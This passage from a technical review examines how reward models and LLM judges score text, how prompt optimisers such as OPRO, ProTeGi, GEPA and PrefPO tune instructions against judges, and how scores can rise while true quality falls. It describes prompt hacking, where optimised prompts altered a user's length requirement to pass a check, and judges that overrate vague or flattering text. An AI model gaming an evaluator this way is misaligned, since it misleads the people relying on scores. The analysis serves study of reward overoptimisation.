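A sparse autoencoder can also form part of the judge. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained a reward model called SARM that calculates its score from the features:

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

Each z is the strength of a feature in the response, and each w is a weight that the model learns from pairwise comparisons. Fewer than 0.3% of the features are active for any one response, so an analyst can list every feature that contributed to its score. GPT-4o described each feature based on texts that activated it. A feature labelled "Ethical considerations" has a weight of +0.000706, and one labelled "Harmful actions and advice" has a weight of −0.000877.

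The feature labels are only approximate, even though the arithmetic is exact. One of the texts that activated the "Ethical considerations" feature was a stock closing line inviting the user to ask more questions. The feature may respond partly to polite sign-offs, in which case a writer who trusted the label would misunderstand how to raise the score.

Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature to increase its influence. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety questions and barely changed for other responses. In the formula, a weight affects only responses in which its feature is active, so the result shows that this feature was active mainly where the team expected. It doesn't confirm the labels of the other features.

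The design did not make the reward model less accurate. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, while the next-best model in the comparison scored 72.5. But an analyst can't use it to explain an existing judge, because SARM requires a new round of training and discards half of the original network's layers.

To probe an existing reward model, an analyst keeps its parameters fixed and trains a simple classifier to predict a label from the internal numbers the model uses to calculate the reward. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If the classifier can tell harmful responses from harmless ones, the numbers contain information about harm.

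The reward model may not use that information. Its internal numbers could record the length of a reply perfectly even if length doesn't affect the reward. On the easier version of Huo and colleagues' test, the best reward model based on Llama 3.1 averaged 79.6% across the six properties, but an ordinary chat model from the same family averaged 75.2%. The classifiers could therefore detect much of this information in a model that hadn't been trained to give rewards.

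Huo and colleagues also propose a way to find which properties a reward model relies on when it scores a particular response. They cluster the model's internal representations of labelled examples, then measure a new response's distance from the centre of each cluster. They interpret a short distance to the harmlessness clusters as a sign that harmlessness mattered to the reward. However, a response could resemble the examples in those clusters even if making it more or less harmful wouldn't change its reward.

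### From a list to a verdict

Suppose ICAI has produced three principles for the bank: prefer the reply that names the cause of the delay, prefer the warmer reply, and prefer the shorter reply. The first favours reply A, and the other two favour reply B, assuming B is shorter. A majority vote picks B. A rule that follows only the most reliable principle might pick A, and so might a language model that is given all three and gives the most weight to the cause. The same list can therefore produce different verdicts, depending on the executor (the rule or model that turns principles into a choice).

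Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this matters. Two of them had also worked on the original ICAI method. The team split the process into three roles: a discoverer proposes the principles, an annotator decides which response each principle favours, and an executor combines those votes. They used six language models and three datasets, with lists of 30 principles, and also tested a refined method called ICAI+.

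| Average result on test data | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model executor and majority vote give the same verdict | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Language-model executor matches the raters | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote matches the raters | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Two different models agree on which response a principle favours | 72.2% | 73.0% |

With the original principles, changing the executor changed more than a quarter of the verdicts. The language model matched the raters more often than majority vote did, but it may not have applied the principles more faithfully. Clifford and colleagues point out that a language model can ignore weak principles, interpret vague ones and add criteria of its own. Some of its accuracy may come from its existing preferences, as the AlpacaEval results without a constitution suggest. Majority vote uses only the annotator's votes, so its 60.7% is closer to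 a measure of what the written principles contribute.

The annotator adds further uncertainty, because two models given the same principle can disagree about which response satisfies it. The 72.2% agreement between models covers only cases where both judged the principle relevant. When one model repeated the task, it agreed with its own earlier votes 80.5% of the time. Clifford and colleagues emphasise that models interpret principles differently, but their figures also show that much of the disagreement would remain if everyone used the same model.

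ICAI+ tests the discoverer's candidate principles on a small sample and drops those that rarely apply or are barely more accurate than guessing. For principles of middling accuracy, typically between 55% and 65%, it shows the discoverer examples where each one succeeded and failed, and the discoverer rewrites the principle. On AlpacaEval, the original method had produced principles about hashtags and unnecessary spacing, while the refined list included principles about complete information and actionable steps, often with exceptions for prompts that ask for brevity.

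Refinement helped majority vote much more than it helped the language-model executor, and the remaining gap between them was within the margin of error. Majority vote, which anyone can check by hand, therefore performed about as well as a language model whose reasoning is hidden. Refinement hardly changed how often different models agreed on a vote, but they agreed slightly less often on whether a principle applied (80.9% of the time, down from 82.8%). Most of this drop came from the weakest model. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the exceptions make the principles more precise but also more complicated.

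A principle can also look accurate because it applies to very few comparisons. In one run with the original method, half of the 30 selected principles each applied to about two or fewer of the 520 training comparisons. The principles averaged 88% accuracy on the training data but only 59% on test data. A principle's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many comparisons it applies to.

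Two very different lists of principles can predict raters' choices about equally well. On PRISM, constitutions from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini predicted 65.7% and 66.0% of the raters' test choices. The first included principles about relationships, the user's feelings and staying in character, while the second included principles about inviting the user to elaborate, regular maintenance and managing cash flow. Writers following different lists would produce different text, and the accuracy figures are too close to justify choosing one list over the other.

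### Testing a principle with edited pairs

All these predictions come from responses that differ in many ways at once, so a principle can predict raters' choices just because it correlates with the real reason for them, as length can correlate with accuracy. *Inverse Constitutional AI* warns that its principles correlate with the raters' choices but may not have influenced them.

Movva and colleagues found that, in Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 percentage points lower. When they read the responses, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question, so the raters were probably rejecting irrelevant advice. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A producer who removed every mention of sustainability would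 make answers worse for people who had asked about it.

An analyst can separate a feature from the things that usually accompany it by changing only that feature in a response and having the judge compare the original with the edited version. In the earlier example of length and accuracy, padding a reply would change its score by a different amount under each set of weights, so one edit could distinguish accounts that fitted the ratings equally well. A reward model can score both versions in seconds.

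In practice, a language model that rewrites a reply to make it longer may also fix the grammar or change the tone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by rewriting twice. A language model rewrote each reply to increase a feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions with each other, so that both would contain side effects of rewriting.

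One study tested how length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness affected the choices of four reward models and three prompted judges. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of responses, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. The judge models contradicted that preference in 39.4% of comparisons. On average, the stronger a feature was, the more likely a reward model was to choose the response (correlation +0.36), while people were slightly less likely to choose it (−0.12).

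How often the reward models disagreed with people depended on the feature. The judge models chose the version with list formatting 89.5% of the time, but people liked it too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. In the ICAI findings from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, raters usually rejected the vaguer response. The prompts were different, but both results suggest that judge models, unlike the people they stand in for, prefer vague answers.

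The results on flattery show why an analyst needs individual verdicts as well as averages. The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but on different pairs, so they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. The prompted judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in the reward models' training data. When only one response in a pair had list formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A small imbalance in the ratings may therefore have become a stronger preference in the reward model. To test this, they added training examples in which they had made the losing response worse in one of these ways, such as by adding jargon.

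After this training, the reward models contradicted the human majority less often, by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. The average rate across all five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement rose slightly for list formatting and flattery, because the training weakened preferences that had not been excessive. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the data and the preferences changed with it. But they also added ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena, so the edited examples may not explain the whole improvement.

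In a related test on the LMArena refusals, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, while other scores stayed about the same. The feature had evidently identified comparisons that influenced what the reward model learned, whatever the original raters' motives were.

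Edited pairs also have weaknesses. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example about the benefits of exercise, the longer response also contains more technical language than the short one, so a judge's preference could reflect either feature. Their tests covered single questions in English, and flattery may work differently over a long conversation. An analyst can edit only a feature that someone has already thought of, but ICAI, ARGO and sparse autoencoders can supply candidates to test one at a time on the judge and on a new group of people.

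## How can upstream text be optimised for an evaluator?

A text producer with a written list of what an evaluator rewards can copy it into the upstream text, for example by telling the bank's model to name the cause of a delay. Prompt optimisation automates this. It can also work without a list by keeping the instructions whose answers score well, which recovers the evaluator's preferences only implicitly.

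### The loop

Most methods repeat the same four steps:

1. A language model or a person proposes an instruction.
2. A second language model, whose parameters stay fixed, follows the instruction and answers a set of sample messages.
3. An evaluator scores the answers.
4. The program revises the instruction in light of the scores and returns to the second step.

The aim is to find the instruction p with the highest value of

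J(p) = average of s(x, y), where the model writes answer y to message x under instruction p

The score s depends only on the message and the answer, so the instruction can change the score only by changing the answer. Two instructions that lead to identical answers get identical scores, even if one is clear and the other is full of mistakes. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026), for example, enforces this separation by withholding the instructions from its judge, so that the judge assesses what an instruction produces rather than its stated aims.

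ARGO used a similar loop to revise a judge's rubric. Here the loop revises the text given to the answering model, and the judge's rubric stays the same.

Scoring takes the most computation. A candidate instruction may do well on one message by luck, so the program has to test it on many. Testing 20 candidates on 50 messages each means scoring 1,000 answers. Researchers developed several of these methods on tasks with known correct answers, where a program can check each answer with very little computation. If a producer replaces the answer key with a judge model, every check requires a call to that model.

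### Search guided by scores

An early method, Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), gives the model that proposes instructions very little information. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed that model the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, plus three sample problems, and asked for a new instruction that would score higher. They made this request eight times per step, for 200 steps by default.

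The test of OPRO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, used 3.5% of the training problems, or about 260, to score each instruction. A full run of 1,600 instructions would therefore need more than 400,000 scored answers. Most of the improvement came early. By step 6, the search had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2% on the training problems. The best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", appeared at step 107 and scored 80.2% on both the training and test problems. The best-known handwritten instruction, "Let's think step by step", scored 71.8% on the test problems.

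A score shows that one instruction beat another but not why, and small changes in wording can change the score a lot. With the same model, "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but an instruction that combined it with "Let's think step by step" scored 49.4%, lower than either alone. The past scores still helped. When Yang and colleagues asked for 50 instructions at once, without any feedback, none beat the starting instruction.

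The search can also favour an instruction that happens to suit the problems used to select it. Yang and colleagues found that, as a result, accuracy was often 5–20% higher on these training problems than on the test problems.

### Editing guided by criticism

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to revise instructions that produce bad answers. Its method, ProTeGi, runs an instruction on a batch of examples and collects the errors. The language model reads the errors four at a time and describes flaws in the instruction that could have caused them. It then edits the instruction to fix each flaw and paraphrases the results to produce more candidates.

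For the late bank card, the criticism might be that the instruction never mentions the courier's record. Pryzant and colleagues call such a criticism a "gradient", after the quantity that determines which way an ordinary training algorithm adjusts a model's parameters. The comparison is loose because an edit based on the criticism may not help, so the program has to test each edit.

ProTeGi carries the four best instructions into the next round, a procedure known as beam search, and runs for six rounds. Each of the four yields up to eight new candidates, and each candidate is evaluated 12 to 50 times, so a full round needs roughly 400 to 1,600 scored answers on top of those used to find errors. Across four classification tasks, including detecting hate speech and sarcasm, the final instructions improved on the starting ones by 15.3% on average. Keeping four instructions instead of only the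 best one helped, raising the score on one task from 0.82 to 0.85.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the optimiser that Nubank used on its judge instructions, also works from written criticism. The evaluator returns a score and any text it produced on the way, such as a list of failed rubric items or an error message from a program. A language model reads this alongside the current instruction and a record of how the system reached its answer, then proposes a revision. If the revision scores better on a small batch, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool.

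GEPA chooses which instruction to revise next by looking at each validation example separately. Suppose three of the bank's instructions have these invented scores:

| Instruction | Late card | Mortgage question | Disputed payment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's record first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Explain each step the customer must take | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
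| Keep the reply brief | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |

A search that always revises the instruction with the highest average score would revise only the second one, and might never add the step of looking up the record. GEPA drops the third instruction, which isn't the best on any example, and picks between the other two in proportion to the number of examples on which each does best. It would revise the first a third of the time and the second two-thirds of the time. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule improved the average score by 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 for always revising the instruction with the highest average.

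In the Qwen3 8B experiments, GEPA used 1,839 to 7,051 scored runs per task, mostly to choose between candidate instructions. Finding the best instructions took only 79 to 737 runs on the training examples that supply the criticism. Reinforcement learning on the same model used 24,000 runs per task and gained an average of 3.68 points, compared with 9.62 for GEPA. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score over six benchmarks from 53.03 to 65.22.

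An instruction developed on one answering model may also help another. Instructions that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.00 points without further changes. The scoring method stayed the same, so the test doesn't show how an instruction would fare with a different judge.

The loop can also lower a score. Agrawal and colleagues set GEPA to do this while keeping the task description intact. It found an instruction, padded with irrelevant facts, that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition maths problems from 76% to 10%. A producer gets an instruction fitted to whatever the score measures, including any mistakes the team made in setting it up.

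### A trained rewriter

OPRO, ProTeGi and GEPA run a new search for each task. *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a small language model to rewrite any prompt in one go. The training data came from about 14,000 stored comparisons in which people or models had picked the better of two responses. ChatGPT read each prompt with both responses and rewrote the prompt to ask for what the better response contained. The small model then learned to turn the original prompts into the rewritten ones.

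This needs no judge calls when a new prompt arrives, because the comparisons are collected and the rewriter is trained beforehand. To test it, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to the original and rewritten prompts. When gpt-3.5-turbo wrote the answers, the rewritten prompts' win rate was 22.0 percentage points higher than their loss rate. When GPT-4 wrote them, the difference was 10.1 points. When gpt-3.5-turbo rewrote the prompts without learning from any comparisons, the difference was only 4.6 points, so most of the larger gain came from information about what evaluators had preferred.

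The rewriter can also damage a prompt. When a prompt included a passage to summarise, the rewriter tended to alter the passage as well as the instruction. Repeated rewriting improved the results for four rounds, then made them slightly worse in the fifth.

### Pairwise verdicts

Singhal and colleagues built PrefPO for producers who have no correct answers to check against. It draws two instructions from a pool and has the answering model follow each one. A judge compares the two outputs using criteria written in plain language, picks a winner and explains what the loser lacked. Another model uses that feedback to revise the losing instruction and adds the new version to the pool. If the pool starts with a single instruction, a language model first writes a variant of it.

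PrefPO runs 15 rounds by default, with one verdict each, so it needs far fewer judge calls than the searches above, although one verdict can cover outputs for up to 50 questions. Singhal and colleagues tested it on 148 prompts that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. The prompts made demands that a program can check, such as a minimum length. After optimisation, GPT-4o passed all 20 attempts on 82.4% of the prompts. TextGrad, a method that repeatedly edits a prompt using written criticism, reached 84.5%, a difference within the margin of error. The team chose each final prompt by its pass rate over 20 attempts and measured success the same way, so both figures may be slightly optimistic.

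Some of the new prompts met the demands by changing them. In one case, TextGrad turned a request for at least 50 sentences into a request for exactly 65. An answer of that length passed the check, but the user could no longer get a shorter one. Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking, and a language model flagged it in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. It also flagged 13% of the original, unoptimised prompts, so the absolute rates are probably too high.

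The judge's ability also limits what the loop can achieve. On a task about which person an ambiguous pronoun refers to, PrefPO reached 82% accuracy when the judge had the correct answers and 68% when it didn't. Adding more examples without answers made no difference, probably because the judge couldn't identify the correct outputs. In a separate test on the 148 prompts, using GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o to revise instructions improved the result by 11.5%, and using it instead of GPT-4o as the judge improved the result by 6.1%.

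### One answer or the best of several

The instruction with the best average score may be the wrong choice for a producer who drafts several answers and sends the one that scores highest. Suppose, with invented scores, that answers under instruction A always score 0.6. Under instruction B, 30% of answers score 0.9 and the rest score 0.4, for an average of 0.55. A is better if the producer sends the first draft. If the producer writes four drafts and sends the best, B has a 76% chance of producing at least one 0.9, and the expected score of its best draft is 0.78, while A's is still 0.6.

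*Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) shows theoretically that a producer who optimises the prompt separately from the way answers are sampled or combined can end up with the wrong prompt, and proposes a method that takes both into account. Before tuning the instruction, the bank in the example would need to decide how many drafts its budget allows.

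### The Swiss law examinations

A producer often doesn't know which judge will score the finished text. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an instruction tuned for one judge also raises the scores another judge gives. They used *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of English and German questions built from law exams at Swiss universities. Their baseline was the instruction that comes with LEXam, which is modelled on how law students approach an exam.

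Elganayni and colleagues had 2,841 questions that require a written answer. They used 60 of them, one from each course, to generate criticism and another 240 to choose between instructions, and kept the remaining 2,541 for the final test. Four models answered the questions: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. Two language models acted as judges, Qwen3-32B and the stricter DeepSeek-V3, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 with the same rubric.

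The team adapted ProTeGi, which requires answers to be marked right or wrong, to work with continuous scores. For each of the 60 questions, they recorded the judge's score for an answer written under the baseline instruction. If the answer written under a new instruction scored lower, it counted as an error. The answering model then read its errors, wrote the criticism and edited the instruction.

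This ran for six rounds, with four answers to every question. Generating criticism took 240 scored answers per round, and testing each candidate took another 960. A full run therefore needed at least 7,200 judge calls, and more if any round produced several candidates. To save money, the team carried only the best instruction into the next round.

The table shows average scores on the test questions, out of 100. The standard errors are between 0.35 and 0.58.

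| Answering model | Scored by | Baseline instruction | Tuned with strict judge | Tuned with lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Strict judge | 46.27 | 49.67 | 53.44 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Lenient judge | 51.91 | 54.22 | 57.36 |
| Qwen3-32B | Strict judge | 55.78 | 58.57 | 59.28 |
| Qwen3-32B | Lenient judge | 60.99 | 61.99 | 65.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict judge | 62.92 | 67.64 | 66.84 |
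| gpt-oss-120b | Lenient judge | 64.17 | 67.38 | 70.68 |
| Qwen3-235B | Strict judge | 56.61 | 62.58 | 68.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lenient judge | 63.00 | 68.77 | 69.74 |

When the same judge guided the tuning and scored the test, the gains ranged from 2.79 to 6.74 points and were spread across areas of law and both languages. Every tuned instruction also beat the baseline when the other judge scored the test, so none of the gains were entirely specific to one judge.

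### Transfer between the two judges

For all four models, instructions tuned with the lenient judge gained more when scored by the strict judge than instructions tuned with the strict judge gained when scored by the lenient one. The difference was largest for Qwen3-235B, which gained 12.06 points from lenient to strict and 5.77 from strict to lenient. Elganayni and colleagues conclude that producers should optimise with lenient judges.

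That comparison sets points from one judge against points from another. The strict judge gave Qwen3-235B's baseline answers 56.61, and the lenient judge gave them 63.00. After the switch, the scores were almost the same, 68.67 and 68.77, so the strict judge's larger gain comes almost entirely from its lower baseline score. A point may also mean different things on the two scales, and lower baseline scores have more room to rise.

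Comparing two instructions using the same judge avoids this problem. Under the strict judge, the instruction tuned for the lenient judge beat the one tuned for the strict judge on three of the four models, by 3.77 points for gpt-oss-20b, 0.71 for Qwen3-32B and 6.09 for Qwen3-235B. It lost by 0.80 for gpt-oss-120b. The two large differences are well outside the sampling error, but the two small ones are each about one standard error if the scores are independent, so either could easily be chance.

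The standard errors cover only the uncertainty in scoring a finished instruction. Elganayni and colleagues ran each optimisation once, with one random seed, and a second run could have produced a different instruction and a different score. Carrying only one instruction from round to round adds to this risk, because a poor edit affects every later round. The 6.09-point difference shows that one instruction was better than another, but showing that lenient judges reliably produce better instructions would require repeated runs.

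The team also tuned Qwen3-32B's instruction using an ensemble that takes the lowest of its judges' scores. The ensemble's score rose by only 0.79 points. When individual judges scored the result, the lenient judge's average rose by 0.99 points and the strict judge's fell by 0.78. All three changes are small enough to be due to chance.

Elganayni and colleagues blame conflicting feedback from the judges. Taking the minimum of the judges' scores may also hide progress. If two judges score an answer 0.7 and 0.4, an edit that raises the first score to 0.9 leaves the ensemble's score at 0.4, so the search doesn't count it as an improvement. Averaging the scores would, but the team didn't test this.

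### Does strict criticism cause overfitting?

Elganayni and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of feedback each judge gave. The strict judge mostly penalised answers for including things they should have left out, which led to instructions full of restrictions and case-specific details. The lenient judge mostly pointed out omissions, which led to flexible outlines that suit many questions. On this account, the instructions tuned with the strict judge overfitted to that judge and the tuning cases, and so suited other judges and cases less well.

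Some of the instructions fit this description. The strict-tuned instruction for Qwen3-32B includes a rule about the tax treatment of general partnerships, which can't help with most law questions. The one for Qwen3-235B warns against moving from one specific article of the criminal code to another. It also wrongly cites Article 303 for defamation, when that article covers false accusation. Neither judge saw the mistake, and the instruction raised both judges' scores by nearly six points.

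Other instructions fit the explanation less well. The strict-tuned instruction for gpt-oss-20b contains no details from particular cases and stays close to the baseline, but it scored 3.77 points lower than the lenient-tuned one with the strict judge. The strict-tuned instruction for gpt-oss-120b is a general four-step outline, the kind that the explanation attributes to lenient feedback. The lenient-tuned instruction for Qwen3-32B has narrow rules, including one on notaries' duties.

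The scores also fit poorly with the idea that the strict-tuned instructions overfitted to their judge. An instruction that had done so should do especially well with that judge and poorly with others, but for three models the strict-tuned instruction came second even with the strict judge. These instructions may instead have overfitted to the 300 tuning questions, or the search may have found worse instructions. The reported scores cover only the test questions. Comparing them with each instruction's score on the tuning questions would help to distinguish these explanations, because an overfitted instruction's score should drop more from the tuning questions to the test questions.

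Uniformly generous marking can't be the cause either. If the lenient judge gave every answer 0.05 more than the strict judge, the search would proceed in the same way. The extra 0.05 would cancel when the search compared each answer with the same judge's score for the baseline, and it wouldn't change which instruction had the highest average. The judges must have differed in which answers they scored higher or in what they wrote about them.

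The two judges also differed in many other ways. DeepSeek-V3 is a much larger model from another developer. Qwen3-32B is itself one of the answering models and belongs to the same family as another, although pairing it with itself produced the smallest of the four gains with the lenient judge. With only two judges, any of these differences could account for the results. Elganayni and colleagues argue that disposition matters more than size because the smaller judge gave better results, but this shows only that the larger judge wasn't better. A more direct test would instruct one model to write strict feedback in one condition and lenient feedback in the other, and would repeat each run several times.

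### Did any lawyer rate the answers?

Elganayni and colleagues report no lawyers' ratings of the optimised answers. They read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains themselves, and found the baseline answers weak and the optimised ones more detailed and legally plausible. Improvements would be easiest to see in those ten, so this is weak evidence about typical answers. All the improved answers were also longer, and the judges didn't lower their scores for length even when they commented on it.

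A lawyer or student might object, for example, to the lenient-tuned instruction for gpt-oss-20b. The baseline tells the model to reply in the language of the question, but the tuned instruction tells it to write in German, though some of the questions are in English. If the model obeyed, some students would have received an answer in the wrong language, yet this instruction produced the model's highest score with both judges.

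Human experts helped to validate the judging method in *LEXam*, and the judges' assessments closely matched theirs. But nobody had tuned those answers to raise a judge's score, so the agreement may not hold for optimised ones. Experts can feasibly rate enough answers to be useful. For *GreekBarBench* (2025), a similar benchmark based on Greek bar exams, two licensed lawyers rated five models' answers to 87 questions, scoring the facts, the legal articles cited and the analysis. If lawyers rated the Swiss answers in a similar way, without knowing which instruction had produced each one, their ratings would help to show whether the gains of 2.79 to 6.74 points reflect better legal work.

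## Do higher scores mean better text?

The tuned instructions in the law-examination study raised two judges' scores, but no lawyer confirmed that the answers were better. A score can rise because the text has improved or because optimisation has produced text that the judge overrates. Both can happen at once, and the second can account for more of the increase as optimisation continues.

### Three instructions and a penalty

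Suppose a producer picks an instruction y at random, at first with probabilities p₀(y), and wants new probabilities p(y) that earn a higher average score. A common objective is to maximise

average judge score under p − β × KL(p, p₀)

The KL divergence grows as p moves away from p₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Developers use the same objective to train language models by reinforcement learning, where y is a response and p₀ describes the model before training. Lambert reports that most implementations as of 2026 use this kind of KL penalty.

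To find the best p, write s(y) for the score and add a constant λ to make the probabilities sum to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(y) is zero:

s(y) − β(ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging this gives

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(s(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The producer therefore multiplies each option's starting probability by exp(score/β). *EXACT* (2026) includes a proof that this solution is unique. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as Bayesian updating, with the starting probabilities as the prior belief and the score as the evidence.

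Suppose the judge scores three equally likely instructions 7.0, 7.5 and 8.0, but their true quality on the same scale is 7.0, 7.8 and 7.2. The judge ranks the worst instruction correctly but reverses the other two.

| β | Chance of each instruction | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33%, 33%, 33% | 7.50 | 7.33 |
| 1 | 18.6%, 30.7%, 50.6% | 7.66 | 7.35 |
| 0.5 | 9.0%, 24.5%, 66.5% | 7.79 | 7.33 |
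| 0.1 | 0.0%, 0.7%, 99.3% | 8.00 | 7.20 |

Quality rises slightly and then falls, while the score keeps climbing. All the probability moves to the highest-scoring option as β approaches zero, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes. A producer who watched only the score would see steady progress, but the final result is worse than picking an instruction at random.

In general, as 1/β increases, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and quality over the texts the producer is currently making. The covariance is positive when higher-scoring texts tend to be better, as they do at the start, because the first instruction has both the lowest score and the lowest quality. Once that instruction becomes rare, the producer mostly chooses between the other two, and the higher-scoring one has lower quality. The covariance reaches zero at the turning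 point, where β is about 1.2. Average quality never gets close to 7.8, because no value of β makes the second instruction the most likely one.

Optimisation removes the texts that the judge correctly marks down and leaves those it may be wrong about, so the judge's accuracy on the starting texts is weak evidence of its accuracy at later stages.

### A model in place of the raters

Tracking true quality throughout an optimisation run would take a very large number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by treating a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of quality. They used this "gold" model to pick the better response in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language model's responses for a smaller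 model's score and recorded the gold model's score alongside it.

They tried best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n drafts, and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the starting model is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 0.64 for 4 drafts, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000, so adding drafts moves the output away from the starting model only slowly.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores:

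- best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × ln d)

The gold score starts at zero, and the constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. a reflects the early gain, and b reflects how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) with a height of a²/(4b), so halving b doubles the peak's height and its distance from the start. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues note that this curve can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

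They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts and then tested it on up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, and those trained on more comparisons also did better. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

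In the reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. The penalty limited how far training moved the model but did not correct the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

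#### Why quality falls

Random error in the judge can't explain the decline. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average then has an expected quality only 1 point above average. Expected quality rises more slowly than the score, but it doesn't decline as the score increases.

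Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Optimisation can then keep raising the score by lengthening answers beyond the point where extra length helps.

The main limitation is that the gold model isn't a person. Gao and colleagues point out that human labellers sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they asked, such as a bank's reply that invents a failed delivery. The experiment measured the gap between a small reward model and the gold model that supplied its labels. Any gap between the labels and what people need is additional.

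### How the curves have held up

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged quality, and the curve used for reinforcement learning fitted its verdicts with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length can't have been the only problem.

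Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design on a larger scale and asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theory, response qualities follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average improvement can be at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. There are two limits because there are two ways to run out of useful choices. A budget of K allows selection from roughly e^K candidates, and M comparisons provide information about at most 2M responses. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is, on average, no more than √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, which is where the square root and the logarithm come from.

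To test the role of data, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on different numbers of them. Each reward model then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The team recorded the highest gold score that each reward model's choices reached at any number of candidates.

For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better than the square-root version when the labels were noisy. For the two larger reward models, with noise-free labels, the square-root version fit significantly better. The evidence is therefore stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons,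 √(ln M) increases by only about 40%.

The results held when the team replaced best-of-n with the exp(score/β) weighting from the example. The team also relates the safe distance to the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues could not do. According to the theory, the KL budget should grow with ln M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify raising the budget by about 2.3, or using about ten times as many drafts in best-of-n. Aouad and colleagues did not test the theory with human preferences or by training a language model.

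#### More accurate judges, worse writers

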